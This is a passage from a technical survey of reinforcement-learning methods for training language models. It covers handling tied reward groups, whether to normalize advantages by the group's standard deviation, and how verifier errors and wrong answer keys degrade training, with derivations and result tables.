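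Predicting which prompts will produce mixed groups takes less compute. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes a buffer of prompts with a high expected learning signal, which the trainer reuses with fresh responses. The method greatly reduced the number of tied groups and sped up early learning, but accuracy eventually levelled off at the same point as the baseline's.

In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) present Pilot-Commit, which first generates a small pilot sample of responses for each prompt. It skips prompts with a pilot success rate below 12.5% or above 75% and generates the remaining responses only for the others. With 64 or 128 responses per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many total responses as Pilot-Commit to reach the same accuracy. DAPO needed 2.3 to 4.0 times as many, and in one of the four settings it never reached that accuracy. With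 only 16 responses per prompt, GRPO needed 1.0 to 1.4 times as many as Pilot-Commit.

Limits on the success rate are also less sensitive to noise than a filter that accepts any mixed group. Suppose the policy always solves a prompt and the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of its answers. A pilot sample of 16 answers looks mixed 81% of the time, but it meets the 75% limit, with 12 or fewer answers accepted, only 7% of the time. However, the limit also removes most prompts that the policy really does fail 10% of the time.

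More samples of the same kind may achieve little for prompts that the policy never solves. *XRPO* (Bamba, Fang and colleagues, 2026) samples extra responses for prompts whose average reward is still uncertain. When every response to a prompt has failed, it adds solved examples of similar problems to the prompt. In a preliminary test with Qwen3-1.7B, these examples led to correct answers on 15% to 20% of the prompts that previously had none. However, the examples come from responses that the verifier accepted earlier in training, so a wrongly accepted solution could be used as an example for other problems.

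### Adding contrast to tied groups

He et al. propose adding invented rewards to the group's statistics. These lie below 1 for an all-correct group and slightly above 0 for an all-wrong group. They don't correspond to any responses and serve only to shift the mean and make the standard deviation nonzero. With one invented reward of 0.5, a group of eight correct responses has a mean of 0.944 and a standard deviation of 0.157, so each response gets an advantage of +0.35. In an all-wrong group of eight with one invented reward, each response gets −0.35.

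This method requires no extra sampling. In the 7-billion-parameter comparison, it reached 74.1% on MATH, compared with 68.3% for dynamic sampling. In a test on the 1.5-billion-parameter math model, applying it only to all-wrong groups raised accuracy from 58.6% to 63.2%, while applying it only to all-correct groups raised accuracy to 60.8%.

Le and colleagues' method, RL-ZVP, sets a separate advantage for each token from its *entropy*, a measure of how undecided the policy was about which token to write. If H is a token's entropy, H_max the highest entropy in the response and α a constant, the advantage is

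αH in an all-correct group, and −α(H_max − H) in an all-wrong group

The tokens where the policy's entropy was highest therefore get the largest rewards and the smallest penalties. The rationale is that these tokens often mark choices between lines of argument, where training should preserve exploration. With the same number of responses as GRPO, RL-ZVP raised average accuracy on six math benchmarks by 2.84 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.15 points for Qwen3-8B. On most of the benchmarks, it also beat dynamic sampling that used several times as many responses.

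Results on all-correct groups are less encouraging. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models only on MATH problems that the starting model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. The table shows average scores over eight benchmarks.

| Treatment | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| Plain GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Three invented zero rewards per group | 30.70 | 35.87 |
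| Correct solutions with the final answer changed | 27.70 | 33.38 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Extra score from a reward model | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Two deliberately wrong solutions per group | 31.53 | 41.22 |

Plain GRPO improved both models a little, perhaps because a prompt can yield eight successes without being fully solved. A prompt with a 90% success rate does so 43% of the time and can still produce mixed groups later. On the larger model, all five versions of the zero-reward method that Yang, Wang and colleagues tried scored below plain GRPO. Instructing the policy to write wrong solutions and putting two of them in each group of eight worked best. Changing only the final answer of a correct solution hurt performance, probably because it penalized sound reasoning.

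Differences in training data plausibly explain why He et al. and Yang, Wang et al. disagree about invented rewards. He et al. trained on a mixture in which only a minority of groups were all correct, whereas Yang, Wang et al. trained only on problems with all-correct groups. He et al. prove that their uniform advantages raise the probability of a correct answer on average, but this effect is tiny when the policy almost always succeeds, and the update then mostly reinforces whichever eight solutions it sampled.

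Invented rewards and RL-ZVP also give up a protection of group comparison. If a checker wrongly rejects all eight answers in a group, plain GRPO makes no update from that group, but these methods make all eight answers less likely. Xin's finding that checker errors cluster within groups suggests that this will happen in practice. If a judge assigns the scores, the trainer also has to decide whether eight identical scores of 4 out of 5 count as success or failure. Subtracting the mean normally cancels the judge's overall harshness, but here that harshness affects the direction of the update.

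Raising the sampling temperature avoids this problem because the rewards still come from real differences between responses. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports gains on math benchmarks from adjusting the temperature according to each prompt's history. In the experiments on all-correct problems, a higher temperature helped the smaller model and slightly hurt the larger one.

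### When to leave a tie alone

A tie is accurate when the responses are equally good by the standard the trainer wants to apply. If only the answer matters, eight correct solutions to an arithmetic problem should get equal advantages, and it makes sense to stop sampling the problem to save compute. Kim and colleagues remove a prompt from later passes through the data when all of its pilot responses are correct. Likewise, if readers have no consistent preference among eight essays, equal rewards are accurate. Breaking that tie with token entropy or a judge's random variation would train the policy on a preference that readers don't have.

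A trainer can find out which kind of tie a run is producing by labeling a sample of tied groups with the same trusted source used to measure the verifier's errors. If a group the verifier marked all wrong contains correct answers, the verifier needs repair, and adding contrast before then would reinforce its mistake. If the answers really are all wrong, the prompt is too hard for now. Pilot-Commit postpones such prompts instead of removing them, since the policy may begin to solve them later. If a judge gives equal scores to responses that people consistently rank in the same order, the trainer needs a finer scoring scale.

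## Deciding whether to divide by the group's standard deviation

A finer scoring scale turns many tied groups into nearly tied ones. Suppose a judge used to give eight essays a 4 each and now gives them scores between 4.0 and 4.2. Standard GRPO no longer skips the group, and dividing by the standard deviation gives these essays advantages as large as those in a group with scores from 1 to 5. This is useful if the gaps reflect quality and harmful if they are mostly scoring error.

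Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much the group counts relative to the other groups in the batch, and how much the rewards count relative to the KL penalty. It doesn't change the signs or order of the advantages within the group. Choosing whether to divide therefore means deciding how much weight to give prompts whose responses score almost the same.

### How division amplifies noise

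The variance of the rewards in a group is roughly that of true quality, Var(f), plus that of the scoring error, σ². Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use this sum to show how division amplifies noise. Division brings the total to 1 in every group, and the share of it that comes from error is

σ² / (Var(f) + σ²) = 1 / (1 + SNR)

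For example, a judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 might score responses to two prompts. The responses to prompt A differ widely in quality, while those to prompt B are nearly equal.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true quality | 1 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of rewards | 1.005 | 0.112 |
| SNR | 100 | 0.25 |
| Share of reward variance due to error | 1% | 80% |
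| Typical advantage with division | 1 | 1 |
| Typical advantage without division | 1.005 | 0.112 |

Division gives both prompts equal weight. Without it, prompt B's advantages are about a ninth as large as prompt A's. In a batch with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, scoring error makes up 40% of the total variance of the advantages with division and 2% without it.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the true differences between prompt B's responses as much as the errors. Random errors therefore mainly make learning slower and less steady. A systematic error does more harm, because division turns a judge's slight preference for length into full-sized advantages in every group of equally good essays.

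### What happened when the division was removed

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, using GRPO with and without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Athene-RM-8B, a reward model trained on human preferences, scored eight responses to each prompt. The researchers then repeated the comparison with two rewards that multiply quality by a measure of how much a response differs from the rest of its group, either in wording or in meaning.

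The table shows the results on AlpacaEval and the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which GPT-4o compares the model's responses with a reference model's. The last column shows the average number of distinct answers the model gives when asked the same question repeatedly.

| Reward | Division | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
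| Quality | yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality | no | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × unusual wording | yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Quality × unusual wording | no | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × distinct meaning | yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × distinct meaning | no | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Removing the division improved the results in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is a 0.9-point drop on Arena-Hard, well within that benchmark's margin of error of three to four points. But each row describes a single trained model, so the table can't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

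The results are consistent with the noise explanation but do not prove it, because the ablation did not measure the reward model's error, and removing the division also changed the balance between the rewards and the KL penalty. Division could also do harm when the scores are perfectly accurate, by training the model on score differences too small to matter to a reader.

On competition mathematics, where a program marks each answer 0 or 1, Li, Zhang and colleagues report that dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. They attribute this to the absence of noise, but the limited range of the standard deviation is probably part of the reason. In a group of eight that contains both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is between 0.331 and 0.5, so division changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51. For an even group size G, the maximum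 factor is G / (2√(G − 1)), which is 2.1 for sixteen responses and 4.0 for sixty-four. Graded rewards have no such limit, because their standard deviation can be arbitrarily small.

### One vote out of forty

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) work through an extreme case with graded rewards in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. They train models to answer Reddit requests for films, books or music with a ranked list of 20 titles. In one version of the reward, each title earns the fraction of people replying to the request who named it. If 40 people replied, the smallest nonzero difference between two rewards is 1/40, or 0.025.

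The trainer compares the titles that eight sampled lists put in the same position. Suppose one person named one of these titles and nobody named the other seven. The mean reward is 0.0031 and the standard deviation, with the G − 1 formula, is 0.025/√8 = 0.0088. The title with one vote gets an advantage of

(0.025 − 0.0031) / 0.0088 = +2.47

and the other seven get −0.35. A title that all 40 people had named would also have received +2.47. Division has multiplied the influence of one vote by 40 relative to a unanimous choice. That vote is also weak evidence about what people in general would recommend. The standard error of a share of 1/40 among 40 people is 0.025, as large as the difference itself.

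Li, Jiang and colleagues describe this as a worst case, and their experimental results are mixed. With this reward and group-level division, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model diverged after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47. With an added control on list length, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model trained normally. Its top 20 included 22.5% of the titles that people had named, compared with 22.0% when the trainer divided by the whole batch's standard deviation.

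They also compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the batch's, using rewards of 0 and 1 in ten combinations of model and dataset. Dividing by the group's scored higher in six combinations and dividing by the batch's in four, usually by less than half a point. So the amplification is real, but it can occur without visibly harming a run.

### Dropping prompts with little variance

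Some trainers remove nearly tied groups instead of changing their weight. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, do this for models that act over several steps, for example in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Their argument starts from a bound on g, the expected update from one prompt when the advantages are not divided:

‖g‖ ≤ √Var(r) × √E‖∇ log π‖²

The right-hand side is the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards times the typical length of a response's log-probability gradient, so the update must be small if the rewards barely vary.

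They also bound the ratio between the length of the expected update and the typical size of its random error. Their limit is √G times the standard deviation of the rewards divided by that of the scoring error. This limit is loose because the variance of the rewards includes the variance of the scoring error, so it never falls below √G, even when the rewards are pure noise. The same proof works with the variance of true quality alone, which gives a limit of √(G × SNR). With eight responses, this tighter limit is 28 for prompt A and 1.4 for prompt B. Dividing by the standard deviation scales the update and its error together, so it does not improve the ratio.

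The KL penalty complicates the choice. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by reward variance and found that the gradient from the rewards grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and a similar term for keeping outputs varied stayed constant. Without division, a prompt whose responses get nearly equal rewards therefore mostly pulls the policy towards the reference model. Dividing strengthens the reward gradient, but on a noisy prompt much of that gradient is error. Wang and colleagues link weak reward gradients to "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning remains varied but stops depending on the problem.

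Their remedy is to rank the prompts in a batch by reward variance and train only on the top ones, keeping just enough to cover 90% of the total variance. On Sokoban, this kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of 8 and raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 12.9% to 23.6% under PPO and from 12.1% to 21.1% under GRPO. In a separate test, training only on the quarter of prompts with the highest variance gave 21.1%, against 11.0% for the quarter with the lowest.

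But high variance can also come from noise, and then the filter selects the wrong prompts. Wang and colleagues tested this on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, by making the outcome of each move more random. The filter helped when up to half of the moves were random, but its advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%. With GRPO on the standard version of the game, the filter lowered the success rate by 3.0 points.

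As a check before training, they suggest computing the reward variance of each prompt, then dividing the standard deviation of those variances by their mean. The result was above 1.1 in two Sokoban runs where filtering helped and 0.33 in a FrozenLake run where filtering lowered performance by 5.0 points. A high value shows that prompts differ in variance, but not why. If a judge scores responses to certain prompts erratically, the filter will tend to select those prompts. A trainer can guard against this by rescoring a sample of responses to estimate each prompt's error variance, then subtracting it from the prompt's reward variance before ranking.

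### The case for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives each prompt a suitable step size. An optimizer can safely take larger steps where the objective curves less. In their analysis, the objective for a prompt is the policy's success rate p, and rewards are 0 or 1, so the reward variance is p(1 − p).

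The curvature of a prompt's success rate, p, is provably at most a constant times the reward variance, p(1 − p). A GRPO step can move the policy to where the curvature is higher, so the bound over the whole step is instead a constant times the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). The standard safe step size is one divided by the curvature, and dividing by the standard deviation scales the step in this way. The standard deviation is 0.5 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 0.0995 for one with a 1% success rate, so division scales up the step for the harder prompt about five times as much.

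The convergence theorem compares upper limits on how far training can remain from a point where the gradient is zero. Dividing multiplies the limit for undivided training by

C = 2.5 × the average standard deviation over prompts and steps

Division therefore has the better guarantee when the average is below 0.4, which is the value for a prompt with a success rate of 20% or 80%. Very easy and very hard prompts lower the average. In the three runs that Ge and colleagues measured, C ended between 0.28 and 0.47.

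The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Each question must have exactly one correct response, the trainer must know the exact gradient and standard deviation, the policy must have a simplified mathematical form, and training on one prompt must leave performance on the others unchanged. Ge and colleagues drop the last assumption for a variant of GRPO described below, but not for GRPO itself. A better upper limit also doesn't guarantee faster learning in practice.

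Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the goal of training as well as its speed. Bay and Yearick show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, it replaces the average success rate with an arcsine transformation of that rate. On the transformed scale, an improvement from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%.

### When division helped in practice

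Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. They compared division by the group's standard deviation, division by the batch's and no division. Training went through three phases:

- **Steps 0 to 100.** The three methods performed alike. Many groups tied, and the prompts in the remaining groups had similar success rates, so dividing by the group's deviation changed little.
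- **Steps 100 to 300.** Success rates spread out, and group-level division took a lead over no division that reached about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones.
- **Steps 300 to 500.** The lead narrowed but persisted. Updates for different prompts interfered with one another more, and accuracy on the easy problems approached its ceiling.

The final accuracies, averaged over three runs, were as follows.

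| Division by | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Batch's standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| Nothing | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

Results varied between runs by 0.4 to 1.5 points. All three methods used the learning rate that worked best without division, so the comparison did not favour division.

The advantage did not appear in every setting. When a 7-billion-parameter model trained on problems, 68% of which it could already solve, group-level division reached 85.9%, batch-level division 85.4% and no division 86.1%, with a variation of about 0.6 points. On a harder training set, group-level division finished about 6 points ahead of no division on the AMC mathematics competition, but Ge and colleagues ran each method only once.

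In the *RAGEN-2* experiments, GRPO had a larger lead on FrozenLake, where it succeeded in 70.9% of games and Dr. GRPO in 23.2%, but the two were within a point of each other on the other three tasks. Reweighting prompts is unlikely to explain the FrozenLake gap, because rewards there are 0 or 1, and with sixteen attempts per prompt, division changes relative weights by a factor of at most 2.1. Dr. GRPO also treats response length differently, and its smaller advantages may have given the other terms in the objective too much influence.

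When outcomes are partly random, removing the division by the standard deviation can make a model's probability estimates better calibrated but slows optimization, according to 2025 work by Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec that Ge and colleagues cite.

### Where the two sides agree

The arguments for and against division concern different kinds of reward. Ge and colleagues assume that the rewards contain no errors, and Li, Zhang and colleagues accept that division helps when rewards are reliable. With an accurate checker, a low variance means that the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails, and a larger step is safe. With a noisy reward model, a low variance often means that the responses are about equally good and most of the remaining differences are error, so the standard deviation no longer indicates curvature. If the scoring error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the rewards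 will have a standard deviation of about 0.1 even on a prompt where every response is equally good.

Both sides also expect the choice to have a limited effect for right-or-wrong rewards in small groups. Ge and colleagues independently arrive at the factor of 1.5 for groups of eight, and give it as one reason the methods performed similarly in their 7-billion-parameter test.

Ge and colleagues' IS-GRPO, which combines the two approaches, scored highest in that test, at 87.1%. It selects prompts in proportion to an estimate of their standard deviation, then divides by the group's standard deviation as usual. A prompt with half the standard deviation is selected half as often but gets twice the scaling, so the two effects cancel. If the estimates are accurate, the average update points in the same direction as it would without division, while each update keeps the adaptive step size. The method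 also stops wasting samples on prompts that the policy has already solved. It would not protect against a noisy judge, because noise raises the standard deviation, which makes a prompt more likely to be selected.

### Choosing a denominator

A trainer can also choose something between full division and none. The table shows five options applied to prompts A and B, in a batch with equal numbers of each.

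| Denominator | Typical advantage, A | Typical advantage, B | Share of variance due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's standard deviation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40% |
| Batch's standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.16 | 2% |
| None | 1.01 | 0.11 | 2% |
| Group's, with a minimum of 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 5% |
| Group's variance averaged with the batch's | 1.15 | 0.22 | 4% |

*Batch-level scaling* still subtracts each group's own mean but divides every advantage by the same number. For the table, that number is calculated from the rewards after subtracting the group means. Ge and colleagues use the raw rewards, which makes it larger when some prompts score higher than others. The relative weights of the prompts are the same as without division, but the advantages no longer depend on the units of the reward, so switching from a five-point to a hundred-point scale does not change the balance with the KL penalty.

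Dividing by one standard deviation shared across prompts, unlike dividing by each group's own, does not correct for a judge who spreads scores more widely on some prompts than on others. If the judge scores code from 1 to 10 and essays from 4 to 6, code would dominate training. A trainer can reduce the problem by computing a separate standard deviation for each type of task.

*A minimum value* for the denominator limits the amplification in nearly tied groups and doesn't affect ordinary ones. The constants that training code adds to the denominator are too small to do this. Li, Jiang and colleagues add 0.0001, which has almost no effect on a standard deviation of 0.0088. A minimum equal to the standard deviation of the scoring error would also do little, because the spread of the rewards already includes that error. In the example, a minimum of 0.1 would leave prompt B's advantages unchanged,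 while 0.2 would reduce them to 0.56.

*Shrinkage* moves each group's variance part of the way towards the batch average (halfway in the table). This also makes the estimate less noisy. With eight rewards from a Gaussian distribution, the measured standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter, so some groups get too much weight by chance. The experiments above compare only group-level, batch-level and no scaling, so only this arithmetic supports using shrinkage or a minimum.

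*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes a related method for training models that operate phone apps, which uses a fixed reference value to determine whether to amplify or dampen a group's advantages. It reports larger advantages throughout training than with GRPO. Larger advantages address a different problem, vanishing updates, but they could make training worse if the remaining reward differences are noise.

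Open projects differ on whether to divide by the group's standard deviation. DAPO does, while Li, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, removed this step from their method. Li, Jiang and colleagues list *Magistral*, Mistral AI's 2025 report on its reasoning models, among the works that use batch-level scaling.

For right-or-wrong rewards from an accurate checker and groups of eight or sixteen, dividing by the group's standard deviation is a reasonable default. For graded scores, the trainer can compare each group's standard deviation with that of the scoring error. Error accounts for a quarter of the variance when the group's standard deviation is twice as large, and half when it is 1.4 times as large. If many groups fall below these ratios, it is safer to use the batch's standard deviation or set a minimum for the divisor. Either change alters the size of some advantages, so the trainer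 should retune the learning rate and the KL penalty before comparing results.

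## Judging how much random error training can withstand

A trainer who has measured a verifier's error rates has to decide whether to train on its verdicts or repair it first. Published advice conflicts, partly because researchers use "noise" for errors with very different effects. Independent flips of right-or-wrong verdicts are the easiest to analyse, and a short calculation shows how much they weaken each update.

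### How much strength the update keeps

Suppose a policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and the verifier accepts a fraction f of incorrect responses and rejects a fraction n of correct ones, independently for each response. As shown earlier, the gap in average reward between correct and incorrect responses then shrinks from 1 to J. The average reward across all responses is

q = f + Jp, with J = 1 − f − n

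Subtracting this mean leaves an expected advantage of (1 − n) − q = J(1 − p) for a correct response and f − q = −Jp for an incorrect one. A perfect verifier would give 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply the expected mean-centred advantages by J at any success rate.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change from √(p(1 − p)) to √(q(1 − q)). El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the expected update then keeps a fraction

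J × √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q))

of its strength. This fraction is also the correlation between the true marks and the recorded ones.

If f = 0.1 and n = 0.2, then J = 0.7. At a success rate of 0.5, the standard deviations of the true and recorded marks are almost equal (0.500 and 0.497), so the update keeps 70% of its strength. At a success rate of 0.95, the true marks have a standard deviation of 0.218, but errors raise the standard deviation of the recorded marks to 0.424. The update then keeps only 0.7 × 0.218/0.424 = 36% of its strength.

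| Success rate | Mean-centred | Standardized, f = 0.1 and n = 0.2 | Standardized, f = 0.2 and n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 45% | 36% |
| 20% | 70% | 66% | 59% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 59% | 66% |
| 95% | 70% | 36% | 45% |

With standardization, false negatives harm training more when the policy usually succeeds, and false positives harm it more when the policy usually fails, because most responses are then incorrect and the verifier has many chances to accept one.

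The formula uses the exact standard deviation, as if the group were very large. In groups of eight, noise weakens the update less than the formula gives when the success rate is high. At a success rate of 95%, a perfect verifier gives all eight responses the same reward in 66% of groups, so the clean update is already weak on average. The noisy update keeps about 58% of it, rather than the 36% given by the formula.

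A higher learning rate can make up for a weaker update, but it also magnifies the random error in that update. If the signal shrinks to 70% of its original size and the random error stays the same, the trainer needs about twice as many groups to get an equally precise update.

### When errors reverse learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this calculation from one update to a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the policy chooses between a correct and an incorrect response to a single prompt, the groups are large and the steps are small. The share b of incorrect responses then changes at the rate

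−η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is positive, the incorrect share falls towards zero. If J is zero, correct and incorrect responses earn the same average reward, and the policy drifts. If J is negative, the verifier accepts incorrect responses more often than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse.

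As long as J is positive, errors in this model slow training but don't reduce final accuracy. Rad and colleagues suggest that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. Their equation implies that the delay grows as the policy improves. With f = 0.1 and n = 0.2, going from 50% to 90% correct takes about 1.7 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and going from 90% to 99% takes about 3.9 times as long. As accuracy nears 100%, almost all the variation in the rewards comes from false rejections.

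To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems using GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. They flipped unit-test results at chosen rates and ran each setting five times. The last column shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the policy solved on its first attempt.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
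| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. Whether noise leaves final accuracy intact is still untested, because the runs stopped after 1,410 updates, when the noisier ones were still behind. Accuracy at J = −0.1 also collapsed much faster than the equation suggests, given that a J of 0.3 moved accuracy by only two or three points in the same time. Rad and colleagues offer a partial explanation. As a model deteriorates, it may write longer responses, which the training software cuts off and scores as zero, and this lowers J further.

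The policy's low success rate explains the gap between the two runs at J = 0.3 better than the paper's analysis of late training does. The paper cites the gap as support for that analysis, but the analysis predicts the opposite order, with the fastest progress when there are no false negatives. At a 13% success rate, with groups of eight, the update keeps about 33% of its strength with the false negatives alone and 27% with the false positives alone. These figures are approximate because the 13% is an average over easy and hard problems.

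### Slower or worse

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that errors lower the final success rate when training includes a fixed KL penalty. The policy moves away from the reference model until the pull of the rewards matches the pull of the penalty. For GRPO, this happens where

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + J/(βσ)

Here p₀ is the reference model's success rate, β is the penalty coefficient and σ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks towards zero as the success rate approaches 100%, so the last term keeps growing until the policy is almost perfect. Errors keep σ well above zero, so the policy settles at a lower success rate. For example, if p₀ = 0.5, β = 1, f = 0.1 and n = 0.2, the success rate settles at 82%, compared with nearly 100% under a perfect verifier.

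This is consistent with Rad and colleagues, who also find that the policy stops short of perfection once they add a KL penalty to their equation. The prediction that errors only slow training holds only if there is no penalty, training is unlimited and J is positive.

With typical penalties, however, the effect is tiny. El Mansouri and colleagues set β to 0.01 and ran most of their experiments with Dr. GRPO, for which the last term is simply J/β. That gives 70 for a J of 0.7 and 100 for a perfect verifier, and either value puts the final success rate indistinguishably close to 100%. The theorem therefore can't explain losses as large as these, measured with Dr. GRPO on two sets of math problems:

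| Model and benchmark | No errors | f = 0.1, n = 0.2 | f = 0.3, n = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

The training setup is a more likely cause. El Mansouri and colleagues stopped training after ten passes through the data, used groups of only five responses, and removed clipping. In a separate test of 50 steps with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, restoring ordinary PPO clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. That test had no error-free run, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy lost to noise can be recovered by clipping. Each figure in the table also comes from a single run, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher with more noise than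 with less.

In practice every run has a budget, so a policy that learns more slowly usually finishes worse as well.

### Flipping one response or the whole group

The formulas so far assume that the verifier errs independently on each response. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compare independent errors with errors that affect a whole group at once. They trained models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward is the share of tests passed. They flipped 10% of the test results in four patterns, drawing new flips each time a problem came up. The table shows the average reward on 90 validation problems at the end of training, with the number of runs in brackets.

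| What flips together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| All tests for the whole group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test for the whole group | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All tests for one response | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| One test for one response | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

Flips that hit individual responses did more harm than flips shared by the group, although most of these settings had only one or two runs.

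The algebra of a whole-group flip is simple. Every reward r becomes 1 − r, so the mean m becomes 1 − m, each deviation changes sign and the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage A turns into −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

If all the rewards in a group flip together 10% of the time, each response's expected advantage is 80% of its clean value. Independent flips at the same rate also have a J of 0.8, but they can change the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, in a group of eight with seven correct responses, the incorrect response has a clean advantage of −2.65. Its expected advantage is −2.12 under whole-group flips and −1.86 under independent flips.

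Tied groups probably matter more. If all sixteen responses in one of Plesner and colleagues' groups pass every test, flipping the whole group changes every reward from one to zero, so the group stays tied and has no effect. Flipping each reward independently with 10% probability instead gives 81% of such groups mixed rewards, which create the false contrasts described earlier.

Plesner and colleagues studied whole-group flips most thoroughly, with three to six runs of Qwen3-8B at each rate. They averaged the reward over two fixed evaluations late in training. Without errors, the average was 0.890.

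| Groups flipped | Expected advantage kept | Change in reward (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 60% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 40% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 20% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0% | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

A policy can evidently learn well from much weaker advantages, but the intervals are consistent with a loss of almost three points at a flip rate of 20%. They reflect variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, but not the uncertainty from testing on so few. At 50%, the test results carry no information, but the policy could still learn from a penalty of 0.25 for responses without a code block, which the flips did not affect. The best scores in those runs averaged 0.599, compared with 0.487 before training.

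Ordinary verifiers don't reverse every verdict in a group, so these results don't show that training can withstand one that misjudges 20% of individual responses. Plesner and colleagues' experiments with unequal error rates also can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. In those experiments, one random decision per group determined whether all passes became failures, and another determined whether all failures became passes. If only one of these changes happened, every response got the same score. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from a negligible effect of the format penalty.

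### Wrong answer keys

Random flips partly cancel because they are independent across responses, but an incorrect answer key causes the same error every time the problem comes up. On that problem the verifier rejects every correct response, so n = 1 and J = −f, where f is the share of incorrect responses that match the key. A verifier with a high average J can therefore still have a negative J on problems with incorrect keys.

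If the policy never produces the wrong answer in the key, f is zero, every response fails, and the group ties. If it sometimes produces that answer, training rewards it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes the same two cases as inactive and active noisy labels.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained on labels of the active kind. They used a dataset from earlier work in which the answer keys for math problems were mistakes made by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they then trained. When they checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form. Using GPT-5 Pro and manual checks, they removed 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answer keys.

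The model trained on these problems scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, than a model trained with correct keys. It scored 10.0 points lower on the AIME competition and 8.5 points lower on the AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but solved fewer problems than the untrained model when each had several. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys, because the incorrect keys matched mistakes it already tended to make.

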